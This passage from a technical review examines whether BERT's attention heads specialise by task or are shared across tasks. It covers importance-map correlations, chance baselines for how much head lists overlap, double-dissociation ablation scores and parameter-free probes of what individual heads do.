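| NER and DEP | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.95 |
| POS and SRL | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.94 |
| NER and joint model | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.73, 0.86 | 0.95 |

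Every pair falls short of its expected value. The shortfall for DEP and SRL is only 0.05, which is too small to trust with three runs per task and an R-squared that depends on which run is used as the third. The shortfalls of about 0.2 for POS with SRL and for NER with DEP are much harder to attribute to noise. So DEP and SRL have closely similar maps, while the maps for POS and NER are partly different.

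The POS map repeats slightly better than the NER map and correlates at 0.84 with the CON map, so it can't be close to random, although He and Choi describe the use of heads for POS as seemingly random. They suggest that the task is easy enough for many small sets of heads to do it.

Other studies also find that importance varies between runs. In *Picking the Underused Heads*, Liu and Chen (2023) ranked the encoder heads of BART-large after fine-tuning it to summarise dialogues. The importance maps changed with the random seed and the learning rate, so they averaged maps from three configurations and found that some heads scored consistently high or low within their layer. Results varied far more in the frozen Llama models that Nam and colleagues gated, where hardly any head was needed in all ten runs for grammar. He and Choi's maps are much steadier than Nam and colleagues' results, so the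 amount of variation evidently depends on the model and the method.

Repeating the fine-tuning misses variation from pre-training, because all of He and Choi's BERT models started from the same pre-trained weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models from scratch with different seeds, up to 50 times for each design. Head numbers don't correspond across these models, because swapping two heads within a layer doesn't change how the layer works. The team therefore compared heads in the same layer of different models and matched each head to the one with the most similar attention weights on the same prompts.

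Heads in the middle layers matched least well. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, made the heads considerably more stable. The weak matches in the middle layers matter for the Stem Cell Hypothesis because BERT's common heads are mostly in its middle layers, although the models tested were not encoders. A BERT with different starting weights might also have common heads, but with different functions or in a different arrangement.

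### How much overlap to expect by chance

Li and colleagues ranked heads for all five tasks within one joint BERT to avoid differences between models. For each task, they gave every head a gradient score and selected the top 30%, or 43 heads. The table shows the percentage of selected heads that each pair of tasks shared, averaged over three training runs.

| | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
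| QQP | 81% | | | |
| QNLI | 84% | 78% | | |
| AG's News | 58% | 64% | 62% | |
| SST-2 | 69% | 63% | 62% | 64% |

Two lists of 43 heads drawn at random from 144 would also overlap. Each head on one list has a 43 in 144 chance of being on the other, so the expected number in common is

$$\frac{43\times43}{144}\approx12.8$$

or 30% of a list. The number follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and its standard deviation is

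$$\sqrt{43\times\frac{43}{144}\times\frac{101}{144}\times\frac{101}{143}}\approx2.5$$

Every pair of tasks in the table shares far more top heads than two random lists would. MNLI and QNLI share the most, 36, and MNLI and AG's News share the fewest, 25 (58%). Even 25 is nearly five standard deviations above the number expected by chance, and two random lists would share 25 or more only about three times in a million.

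The same figures also show that MNLI and AG's News each have 18 top heads that the other lacks. A change of seed can't explain this gap, because both lists in each run come from a single set of weights, and the datasets are large enough to keep sampling error in the scores small. An average percentage doesn't show whether the same 18 heads would differ in another run.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicts between a prompt and what they learned in training, uses this hypergeometric baseline to calculate an exact probability for each overlap it reports. But the baseline treats all heads in a model as interchangeable, so the overlap can rise above 13 just because the tasks tend to keep heads in the same layers.

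A baseline matched by layer is stricter because it keeps the number of heads that each task selected in each layer and randomises only which heads they are. If task A selects $a_l$ of the 12 heads in layer $l$ and task B selects $b_l$, the expected overlap in that layer is $a_l b_l/12$. BERT-base also has 12 layers, so the total takes a convenient form:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{12}\frac{a_l b_l}{12}=\bar a\,\bar b+\mathrm{cov}(a,b)$$

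$\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average numbers per layer, 3.58 for both tasks, and their product is the earlier 12.8. The covariance measures how much the two tasks concentrate on the same layers. When they do, the overlap expected by chance rises by the covariance.

Li and colleagues' selections are uneven across layers. The average number of selected heads rises up to the fourth layer and then falls, and tasks differ most in layers 1 and 6. The right baseline for most pairs is therefore probably above 13. But a baseline of 25 would require severe concentration, such as two tasks that both select 9, 9, 8 and 8 heads from the same four layers and only one or two from each of the others. For a baseline of 36, both tasks would have to select three entire layers and single heads from seven others. Layer preferences are therefore very unlikely to account for the overlap between MNLI and QNLI,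 but they could account for a good part of the overlap between MNLI and AG's News.

The same problem affects He and Choi's correlations. If every task kept all 48 heads in layers 5 to 8 and another 24 chosen at random from the other eight layers, any two tasks would share about 54 of their 72 heads, and their masks would correlate at 0.5. The observed correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 are higher, which suggests that tasks also tend to keep the same heads within layers. Measuring how strong this tendency is would require a layer-matched test, such as shuffling each task's rates within every layer many times and recomputing the correlation each time.

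*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies both kinds of baseline to the heads that language models use for flattery and for lying. It limits each list to the square root of the number of heads, so that two random lists share about one head. For BERT-base, this would mean comparing the top 12.

A layer-matched baseline may be too strict for some purposes. If two tasks both depend on the middle layers because those layers hold the information they need, that is also a kind of sharing, and the baseline discards it. But gradient scores can be larger in some layers for reasons unrelated to the task, and Li and colleagues' formula doesn't normalise by layer. Reporting both baselines would separate agreement about layers from agreement about heads.

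### Similar tasks and different languages

In Li and colleagues' table, MNLI, QQP and QNLI overlap with one another by 78% to 84%, while all other pairs are below 70%. All three tasks involve judging how two texts relate. However, overlap does not fully predict the effect of removing heads. SST-2 overlaps most with MNLI, but removing a different task's top heads comes closest to causing the damage that SST-2 suffers when it loses its own.

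Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, found a similar grouping with a different score and with separate BERT models for each task. Their method estimates how much each attention weight contributes to the answer. It scales a layer's weights up from zero to their normal values, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the weight:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

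Here $A_h$ is the head's table of attention weights, $A$ contains the tables of all heads in the layer, $F$ is the model's output and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A head's importance is its largest entry on each text, averaged over 200 held-out texts. Because the score averages the gradient along the whole path, it depends less on the slope at a single point than Michel and colleagues' shortcut does.

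The scores correlated strongly between MNLI, RTE and MRPC, which all compare two texts. The important heads for SST-2 differed from those for RTE and MRPC. Hao and colleagues conclude that similar tasks fine-tune the same subset of heads. This is plausible, but SST-2 is also the only task with a single text as input, so the difference may come from the input format rather than from task similarity. They also used the Pearson correlation, in which a few heads with extreme scores can outweigh the other hundred or more.

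Another comparison holds the task constant and varies the language. In *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied two encoders pre-trained on many languages, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R. The tasks were POS, NER and slot filling, which means labelling the details of a request, such as the departure city in a question about flights. Each task covered nine languages. For each language, they fine-tuned a model for three epochs and then summed the absolute gradients at each head on separate development data. They normalised the sums by layer and compared the resulting head rankings using Spearman's rank correlation.

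| Task | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| POS | 0.67 to 0.87 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| NER | 0.38 to 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Slot filling | 0.62 to 0.89 | 0.90 to 0.98 |

The low correlations for NER in mBERT all involve Urdu, and without it they range from 0.65 to 0.87. Urdu's training set had about 290,000 sentences, about 14 times as many as the next largest, so its model got much more training in the same three epochs. The extra training can't be the whole reason for the low correlations, because in XLM-R the Urdu head ranking for NER correlates at 0.88 or more with the ranking for every other language.

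Ma and colleagues conclude that the important heads for a task are almost the same in every language. The rankings are repeatable across languages, but the study correlates them only between languages within a task, not between tasks. If XLM-R's rankings for POS and NER also correlated at 0.95, the agreement across languages would reflect the pre-trained model more than the task. The study therefore also needs a comparison across tasks, just as He and Choi's comparison across tasks needs repeated runs.

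Their pruning test does little to show that the top-ranked heads are important. They pruned different numbers of the highest-ranked heads in mBERT, up to 12, fine-tuned the model again each time and took the best score. For NER, the average loss was 1.16 points with the top-ranked heads pruned and 1.10 with randomly chosen heads pruned. They support the ranking by citing the 14 of 16 NER experiments in which pruning the top-ranked heads lowered the score. Fine-tuning may have made up for the missing heads, and taking the best of up to 12 attempts hides the worst losses.

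### Overlap in large language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare short lists of heads in large language models. Many use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. It gives lower figures than the overlap percentages above. Two lists of 43 heads with 25 in common have an overlap of 58% but a Jaccard index of 25/61, or 0.41. The values expected by chance are 30% and 0.18.

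Several of these studies find more overlap between related abilities. *ALPS* (2025) compares the top 10% of heads for general instructions, code and mathematics. The heads for general instructions and code overlap notably, perhaps because the code data contain many instructions in ordinary language. The mathematics heads are more distinct, though some heads are important for all three. In *CASS*, coding and mathematics overlap moderately, unlike many other pairs.

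The best-controlled comparison is *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), which switches heads off to find which ones matter when a model reproduces passages from its training data, then compares the top 20% between examples. Examples from the same domain show how much overlap to expect when the task stays the same. Overlap within a domain is high and increases with model size, while overlap between domains is lower and decreases as models get larger. Unreliable rankings alone therefore can't explain the difference. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, about 1.4% of heads are still important in every domain, whereas random lists would have just 0.03% of heads in common even with only five domains.

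Overlap also depends on how many heads each list includes. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports that the lists for grammar and arithmetic have a Jaccard index of about 0.2 in Gemma-9B when they include weaker heads, and that the strongest heads barely overlap between tasks. Shorter lists overlap less even by chance. Two random halves of a model's heads have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.33, and two random twentieths only 0.03. The decline in overlap therefore supports the idea that models share minor heads and specialise the major ones only if it is steeper than the decline expected by chance.

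The scoring method can affect which components appear important more than the task does. When Li and Subramani used the first of their two methods, the sets of important components for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The sets that the two methods produced for the same task had an index of only 0.23. A researcher who scored one task with the first method and another with the second could easily mistake the difference between methods for specialisation.

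The overlap of 0.56 is little evidence about heads alone, because it also counts feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, these blocks are only about 4% of all components but make up as much as 41% of a task's set. If both tasks select most of the blocks, their overlap will be high whatever heads they select. A fair baseline would draw the same number of blocks and heads as each set contains, just as a baseline for heads should match the layers. Li and Subramani examined the few heads that all tasks shared in this model and found that they had general-purpose roles.

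Even the order in which a program lists the heads can create overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found that many heads in the models it examined had exactly the same score. The top-ten lists overlapped heavily when ties were broken by a fixed rule, but much less when they were broken at random. If the same 50 heads tie for first place on two tasks and the program always takes the ten with the lowest index numbers, the two lists will be identical, even though there is no evidence that those ten matter more than the other 40. Exact ties are unlikely with averaged gradient scores, but gates that have all settled at nearly 0 or 1 can produce them once a program rounds the rates.

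## Removing one task's heads and testing the others

Two tasks' lists of top heads can overlap even if the tasks don't both need the shared heads. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues removed each task's top heads from a trained joint model and measured every task after each removal. Their method comes from neuropsychology, where researchers use brain injuries to work out which abilities depend on separate parts of the brain.

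### Double dissociation

An injury that leaves a patient able to read common words but not rare ones doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for each. Rare words are harder, so damage to a single system would affect them first. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, credits Hans-Lukas Teuber with addressing this problem in 1955 by asking for a second patient with a different injury and the opposite pattern. In a well-known example, the patient HM could repeat a string of digits but could not form new long-term memories, while another patient, KF, could learn new material but could recall only the first of two digits. If one kind of memory were more fragile, both patients should have lost the same kind.

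Tim Shallice later showed that a double dissociation can still mislead, as Davies explains. Performance on one task might hold up under moderate damage and then collapse, while performance on another declines steadily. A mildly injured patient would then do better on the first task and a severely injured patient better on the second, even if both tasks used the same system. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the two patients on each task and find that patient A does better than patient B on one and worse on the other. Different amounts of damage to one system can't produce that result, because the more damaged patient would never do better on either task.

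For attention heads, two copies of one model, each with different heads switched off, take the place of the two patients. The copies are identical before the removal, as two people never are. Comparing them also tests whether a task's performance drops without the heads kept for it, which a utilisation map can't test.

### The dissociation score

Li and colleagues switch off one task's top 30% of heads by gradient score (43 heads in BERT-base), all at once and without retraining, and then test all the tasks. They compute the gradient scores on training examples. If $H_B$ is the list of top heads for task B, the relative performance on task A without those heads is

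$$RP_A(H_B)=\frac{\text{score on A without } H_B}{\text{score on A with all heads}}$$

The dissociation score for task A is the extra harm from losing its own top heads instead of B's:

$$D_A=RP_A(H_B)-RP_A(H_A)$$

$D_B$ is the same with the tasks exchanged, and the score for the pair is the average of the two. With $n$ tasks, the first term becomes an average over the other tasks' lists:

$$D_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}RP_i(H_j)-RP_i(H_i)$$

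If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are both positive, Li and colleagues call the result a double dissociation. They call specialisation "distinct" only if the two scores average at least 10%. If one score is above 10% and the other is below zero, they call the result a single dissociation.

Their results for a BERT-base trained on AG's News and QNLI show why the comparison has to stay within a task.

| Heads removed | AG's News | QNLI |
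|---|---|---|
| None | 94.13 | 91.13 |
| Top heads for AG's News | 85.94 | 65.04 |
| Top heads for QNLI | 92.44 | 52.95 |

Removing the top heads for AG's News lowers that task's score by 8 points and QNLI's by 26. Each task still loses more without its own top heads than without the other's, so the larger drop for QNLI in this row does not mean that the heads belong to QNLI. Comparing scores down each column gives $D=(92.44-85.94)/94.13=6.9\%$ for AG's News and 13.3% for QNLI, or 10.1% on average. The pair therefore just passes the threshold for distinct specialisation, although QNLI depends heavily on the top heads for AG's News.

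The sign of the score is weak evidence of specialisation. $H_A$ contains the heads that the gradient score predicts will matter most to task A. If the prediction is any good and the tasks rank their heads even slightly differently, removing $H_A$ should harm A more than removing $H_B$ does. Li and colleagues attribute negative scores on both tasks to a faulty ranking. The size of the score is more informative, but interpreting it requires a measure of noise. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003) argue in *Wanted* that neuropsychologists should define dissociations by statistical tests. The 10% threshold is a fixed cut-off, and Li and colleagues report the average dissociation scores over three random seeds but not their spread.

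### Ten pairs of tasks

Li and colleagues trained joint models on every pair of their five tasks, using seven pre-trained models: GPT, GPT-2, TinyBERT, two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3. Both scores were positive for all ten pairs in every model whose encoder they fine-tuned. The average over the ten pairs was 13.4% for RoBERTa, 10.9% for DeBERTaV3 and 8.8% for BERT-base. Four of the BERT-base pairs were above the threshold. The table gives the BERT-base results in percent and compares them with results from training only the output layers on a frozen encoder.

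| Pair | Score for first task | Score for second task | Average | Average, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, QNLI | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| MNLI, QQP | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| QQP, QNLI | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| AG's News, SST-2 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| MNLI, SST-2 | 13.8 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| QQP, SST-2 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| QNLI, AG's News | 13.3 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
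| MNLI, AG's News | 11.4 | 16.3 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| QNLI, SST-2 | 32.9 | 3.3 | 18.1 | 4.9 |
| QQP, AG's News | 29.0 | 10.4 | 19.7 | 2.4 |

Several of these results are lopsided. MNLI and SST-2 count as a double dissociation, but the SST-2 score of 0.2% is only about two sentences if the test used the standard development set of 872. QNLI and SST-2 pass the threshold almost entirely because of QNLI. Such results are good evidence that one task has its own heads, but little evidence that the other does.

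With the encoder frozen, the average over the ten pairs drops from 8.8% to 2.5%, so most of the specialisation seems to develop during fine-tuning. Part of the drop may occur because a frozen BERT usually performs these tasks less well, which leaves less performance to lose when heads are removed.

In computer vision, Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) found in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed largely separate systems for the two. According to Miao (2025), they used the same kind of test, removing the top 20% of filters in a late layer that mattered most to each task.

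### Similar tasks and similar inputs

The scores are lowest for MNLI, QQP and QNLI, which all involve judging how two texts relate. To test whether task similarity explains this, Li and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. One compares the vectors that models fine-tuned on different tasks produce for 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. Another measures how well training on one task transfers to another. The other two compare the relations among sentence vectors, and how well the vectors predict brain scans of five people reading short passages. By all four measures, more similar tasks had lower dissociation scores.

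But the similar pairs also tend to have the same input format. MNLI, QQP and QNLI take two texts, while AG's News and SST-2 take one. Pairs with the same format average 3.0%, and pairs with different formats average 12.7%. Li and colleagues separated the two explanations by building a new task, AG-Pair, from the texts in AG's News. The model sees two news texts and decides whether they are on the same topic. AG-Pair also has 120,000 training examples, and every text occurs twice.

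If format determined the score, switching to AG-Pair should lower the score with QNLI, because both tasks now take two texts, and raise the score with SST-2, which takes one.

| Pair | Average score | Points the news task loses without its own top heads | Points it loses without the other task's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, QNLI | 10.1% | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| AG-Pair, QNLI | 10.6% | 38.3 | 29.9 |
| AG's News, SST-2 | 3.5% | 4.8 | 2.0 |
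| AG-Pair, SST-2 | 4.1% | 27.0 | 22.9 |

Neither change happened, and Li and colleagues conclude that similarity matters more than format. That fits the dissociation scores, but the last two columns show that format has a large effect the scores don't capture. Removing QNLI's heads does 21% as much damage to the news task as removing the task's own heads when the task takes one text, and 78% as much when it takes two. For SST-2's heads, the figure rises from 41% to 85%. Comparing two texts apparently makes a task depend on many more heads, including heads that rank highly for a task with just one text.

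The control also has a weakness. Without its own top heads, AG-Pair scores 56% in the QNLI model, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its score could not drop much further, which may have kept its dissociation score low.

### Five tasks in one BERT

Li and colleagues also trained one BERT-base on all five tasks. The fourth column of the table gives each task's average score after removing the heads on the other four tasks' lists, one list at a time. The last column divides the average drop in score from these removals by the drop from removing the task's own top heads.

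| Task | All heads | Without random heads | Without another task's top heads | Without its own top heads | Damage that also occurs with another task's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.9 | 80.7 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 76% |
| QQP | 87.6 | 85.4 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 75% |
| QNLI | 90.3 | 85.1 | 66.4 | 57.5 | 73% |
| SST-2 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 82.5 | 69% |
| AG's News | 94.5 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 80.0 | 28% |

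Each task does worst when its own top heads are removed, so all five dissociation scores are positive. But the scores average 7.3%, which is below the study's threshold for distinct specialisation.

(The summary row of the published table gives 11.07% for QNLI and 9.84% for AG's News. These two figures appear to be swapped. For QNLI, the accuracies in the same table give $(66.4-57.5)/90.3=9.8\%$, and for AG's News they give 11.1%. The pairwise scores in the appendix average to 9.84% for QNLI and 11.07% for AG's News, which confirms the swap.)

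MNLI loses 25.7 points without its own top heads and 19.6 points without another task's, so about three quarters of the damage doesn't depend on which task's top heads are removed. MNLI loses only 3.2 points when 43 random heads are removed, so the number of heads removed can't explain this. Subtracting that loss from both figures still leaves a share of 73%. For AG's News, the same correction lowers the share from 28% to 23%.

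The results differ widely between pairs of tasks. MNLI loses 24.6 points without QNLI's top heads but 14.4 without SST-2's. AG's News loses only 2.5 to 3.0 points when the top heads for MNLI, QQP or QNLI are removed, but 8.0 when those for SST-2 are removed. So AG's News is nearly independent of three tasks but shares a good deal with SST-2, which the average of 28% does not show.

Dependence can also run mostly one way. The lists for MNLI and AG's News have about 25 heads in common. Removing the AG's News list lowers the MNLI score by 18.0 points, while removing the MNLI list lowers the AG's News score by only 2.5. Although selection puts the shared heads on both lists, the model can evidently do AG's News nearly as well without them, as long as it keeps the other 18 heads on that task's list.

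### Scores close to guessing

QNLI has two possible answers, so guessing gets about 50% right. Its score is 57.5% without its own top heads, 60.8% without QQP's and 61.4% without MNLI's. These scores are all so close to chance that they could hardly differ much, even if QNLI relied on its own heads far more than on the others. So the 73% in the table may overstate how much of QNLI's damage is common.

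Floors also make the dissociation scores hard to compare between tasks, because the formula divides by the full score and ignores what guessing would achieve. QNLI can fall from 90 to 50, so its dissociation score can't exceed 45%. AG's News has four topics and can fall from 94.5 to 25, which allows a score of up to 74%. Dividing by the gain over guessing puts the tasks on the same scale:

$$D_i'=\frac{\text{score without others' heads}-\text{score without own heads}}{\text{full score}-\text{guessing score}}$$

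This gives 22% for QNLI, 15% for AG's News, 12% for MNLI and 7% for SST-2, so QNLI moves from below AG's News to well above it. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, rescale their results similarly. They subtract the score a language model gets when every component carries information from a misleading input.

### What the common damage doesn't show

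The 76% for MNLI measures the damage from removing many heads. That damage can't always be divided neatly among them, so the figure is not necessarily the share of MNLI's work done by heads that serve every task. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. For each of two tasks, called Cinderella and sandwich, the study looked for a set of heads whose removal made a classifier label the model's answers as a given language impairment, such as aphasia. The two tasks' sets had heads in common in seven of the nine pairs it examined.

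Removing only the common heads never produced the impairment on either task, and neither did removing only the heads that belonged to one of the two sets. Only removing a combination of both produced it. Li and colleagues removed whole lists, so their results don't show whether the same is true in BERT. A direct test would remove the 25 heads that the MNLI and AG's News lists share, and then the 18 that appear on only one of the two lists.

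A double dissociation can also occur when two tasks share almost all their parts. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. People digest both foods with the same system, apart from some small chemical differences, so the allergies don't show that there are separate systems. Chater adds that a dissociation can arise even if two tasks use all the same parts, when one task has a backup for a damaged part and the other doesn't. Self-repair in language models could have the same effect.

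Even a clean dissociation may reveal little about what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early games console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three tested games from starting, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but they aren't specialised for that game. They implement simple operations, such as adding bits, that one game happens to need and another doesn't. Similarly, a head that only QNLI needs could perform a general operation that the other four tasks happen not to use.

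### How the two studies fit together

The removal results are compatible with He and Choi's similar maps if a model has a large set of heads that tasks share and a smaller set specific to each task. All the tasks in the five-task BERT except AG's News show this pattern. For each of these four tasks, removing another task's top heads causes 69% to 76% of the damage that removing its own top heads causes. "Specialised" fairly describes the remaining quarter of MNLI's damage, but it would be misleading to apply the word to all of it.

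The two studies also measured different things. A correlation between utilisation maps emphasises the core that tasks share, because it is high when the maps agree on most heads, even if they differ on a few important ones. A dissociation score subtracts whatever two removals have in common, including that core, and keeps only the difference.

The tasks probably contribute too. Three of He and Choi's five tasks concern how the parts of a sentence relate. If these three are as similar to one another as MNLI, QQP and QNLI are, the dissociation scores suggest they should have few heads of their own. The close match between the maps for dependency parsing and semantic role labelling is consistent with this. But He and Choi describe the five tasks as very distinct, and nobody has measured their similarity with Li and colleagues' methods.

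He and Choi's masks show which heads can be enough for a task once the weights have adapted, while removing heads without retraining tests which ones a finished model depends on.

Training also differs. In each of He and Choi's single-task models, training can improve whichever pre-trained heads suit the task, without competition from other tasks. In a joint model, tasks that would use the same head differently may come to rely on different heads. The small scores with a frozen encoder are consistent with this, because they suggest that the pre-trained heads start with little specialisation. But joint training could also lead tasks to share heads, since all the tasks update the same weights. The obvious experiment is to apply the removal test to He and Choi's five tasks, in both joint and single-task models.

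Large language models show a similar mixture. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* finds task-specific heads by switching off many random subsets of heads and fitting a linear model to the resulting drops in performance. This needs up to 50 times fewer tests than removing heads one by one. Keeping the task-specific heads but removing most of the others gave poor results, so although these heads are necessary, they depend on much of the rest of the network.

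Hanna and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping only one task's components and checking whether they could perform another task. They compared five tasks of linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five that need reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a capital city. The connections selected for pairs of form tasks had a median Jaccard index of 0.15, hardly more than the 0.11 for pairs that combined a form task with a reasoning or knowledge task. Yet the components for one form task performed other form tasks better than they performed the reasoning and knowledge tasks. Pairs of tasks with similar overlap can therefore differ in how well one task's components perform the other task.

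### Controls for a repeat

Random heads removed as a control should come from the same layers as the heads they are compared with. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing ten heads important for translation weakened two language models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. Removing random heads from the same layers had an effect of about the same size, so only the consistent direction of the effect still suggested that the tasks share heads. Li and colleagues do not describe matching their random heads by layer. Since their selected heads cluster around the fourth layer, some of the damage seen across tasks could come from losing many heads in the same part of the network.

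The test should be repeated with different numbers of heads removed. In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025), removing more than 25% of heads at random caused a sharp decline, so a 30% cut in that setting would mix general damage with the loss of particular functions. Li and Subramani tested five cut sizes between 1% and 30%. Smaller cuts would also keep QNLI scores above their floor, as would measuring the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

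The most useful addition would be a baseline for the dissociation score. A researcher could rank the heads for MNLI twice, on separate halves of its training data, and treat the halves as two tasks. Any dissociation score between the halves would come from noise in the ranking. Repeating the procedure with more seeds would show how far the score for two real tasks exceeds that baseline.

Li and colleagues describe their results as a lower limit on specialisation, because a better ranking, or re-ranking the heads after each removal step, might find heads that matter more to one task. A better ranking could equally find more of the heads that every task needs. A repeat of the experiment should therefore report separately the damage from removing a task's own heads, other tasks' heads and matched random heads.

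## Probing what each head does for each task

Removing a head shows whether performance on a task drops without it, but two tasks can depend on the same head for unrelated reasons. To find out what individual heads do, He and Choi used probes, which test whether part of a network contains some piece of information. They probed BERT before fine-tuning and then the single-task and joint models. Most probes are small classifiers trained on the network's vectors, but He and Choi designed two "parameter-free" probes, which have no weights to train.

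### Two probes without training

Dependency parsing and semantic role labelling both identify links between words, and the attention probe checks whether a head's attention weights match these links. For each link in the correct analysis, the probe finds the word that receives the most attention from the word at one end, and counts a hit if this is the word at the other end. Each head gets a separate score for each label.

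The table applies the probe to an invented head and the sentence "Maria sold the car in March". The verb "sold" is the root, the one word that depends on no other. BERT adds a marker to the start of every text, and He and Choi treat the root as depending on this marker, so the root has a correct link too.

| Word | Depends on | Label | Attends most to | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | sold | subject | start marker | no |
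| sold | start marker | root | start marker | yes |
| the | car | determiner | start marker | no |
| car | sold | direct object | sold | yes |
| in | sold | preposition | start marker | no |
| March | in | object of a preposition | start marker | no |

This head scores 100% for direct objects and roots and 0% for the other labels. It could also score well on semantic role labelling, where the link between "car" and "sold" is correct too.

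The other three tasks put labels on words or phrases, so He and Choi probe the head's output, its weighted average of value vectors, instead of its attention weights. Write $a_{h,i}$ for the output of head $h$ at word $i$. The attended-value probe averages the outputs of all $n_y$ words with label $y$, then gives each word the label with the nearest average:

$$\mu_{h,y}=\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}a_{h,i},\qquad \hat y_{h,i}=\arg\min_y\; d(a_{h,i},\,\mu_{h,y})$$

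where $d$ is a measure of distance. Suppose a head's output had two numbers instead of 64, with an average of (4, 1) for common nouns and (1, 3) for past-tense verbs. If the output at "car" is (3, 2), its squared distance is 2 from the noun average and 5 from the verb average, so the probe correctly picks "noun".

A head can score a hit without identifying the word's class. For example, in "the car", a head that copies the previous word outputs roughly the vector for "the" at the position of "car". That output may well lie near the noun average, since nouns often follow "the".

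### Heads as parsers

The attention probe follows Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues' *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). They treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a parser that needs no training, and scored the two directions of each link between words separately. BERT splits about 8% of words into several tokens. For these words, they summed the attention to the tokens and averaged the attention from them.

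Like Voita and colleagues, they compared each head with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance. The table gives the percentage of links found by the best head and by the best fixed distance.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | "up" in "gave up" | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | "the" and "car" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | "car" and "sold" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
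| Object of a preposition | "March" and "in" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | "car" in "car door" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | "Maria" and "sold" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The particle score is the highest, but it is weak evidence of sensitivity to grammar because a particle nearly always follows its verb directly. The direct-object score is much better evidence, at 47 points above the baseline. No head does well on all relations combined. Scores from He and Choi's attention probe also need to be compared with the baseline, since a head that attends to the next word will find many links without any sensitivity to grammar.

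### What He and Choi found

One head in BERT finds the root of the sentence 96.25% of the time before any fine-tuning. That score may not reflect knowledge of grammar, because a head that attends to the start marker from every word, like the invented one above, would find every root while treating "sold" no differently from "Maria". The probe scores only the root words, so attending to the marker from other words doesn't lower the score. Clark and colleagues found that many heads in BERT's early layers attend heavily to the start marker. They avoided this problem by ignoring the marker.

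A better test would count false positives. In a 20-word sentence, a head that picks the marker for every word identifies the root correctly but also labels the other 19 words as roots, so only 5% of its choices are correct. This explanation of the 96.25% is untested, but anyone with the attention weights could check it quickly.

The scores for dependency parsing barely change with fine-tuning. Pre-training may already have produced most of the useful links, or fine-tuning may improve parsing in ways that the probe misses. The parser's output layer uses the final word vectors, not the attention weights, so training does not directly push a head's strongest attention towards the correct word.

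Part-of-speech scores, by contrast, rise after single-task training and fall in the joint model. This initially seems to support the Stem Cell Hypothesis, since heads seem to specialise when trained on one task and to lose that ability when five tasks compete.

He and Choi also argue that some heads must have several roles, because the five tasks have 203 labels in all and BERT-base has only 144 heads. The conclusion is probably right, but the argument is weak. If one head is picked as the best for each of the 203 labels, some heads must be picked more than once, whatever those heads do. Even random choices would pick about 109 heads at least once and never pick the other 35.

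The argument also holds only if each label has its own head, but a label may need several heads or none. A single head that links "car" to "sold" can serve both one of the parser's labels and one of the role labeller's, so the 203 labels aren't 203 separate functions.

### When no single head marks the nouns

The best single-head probe score for common nouns falls from 91.4% to 54.8% in the joint model, but POS accuracy falls only from 98.32% to 98.25%, or seven more errors in every 10,000 words. This suggests that tagging doesn't depend on that one head. If common nouns make up an eighth of the words, noun accuracy would drop by about 0.6 points even if all seven extra errors fell on them, compared with 36.6 points for the probe score.

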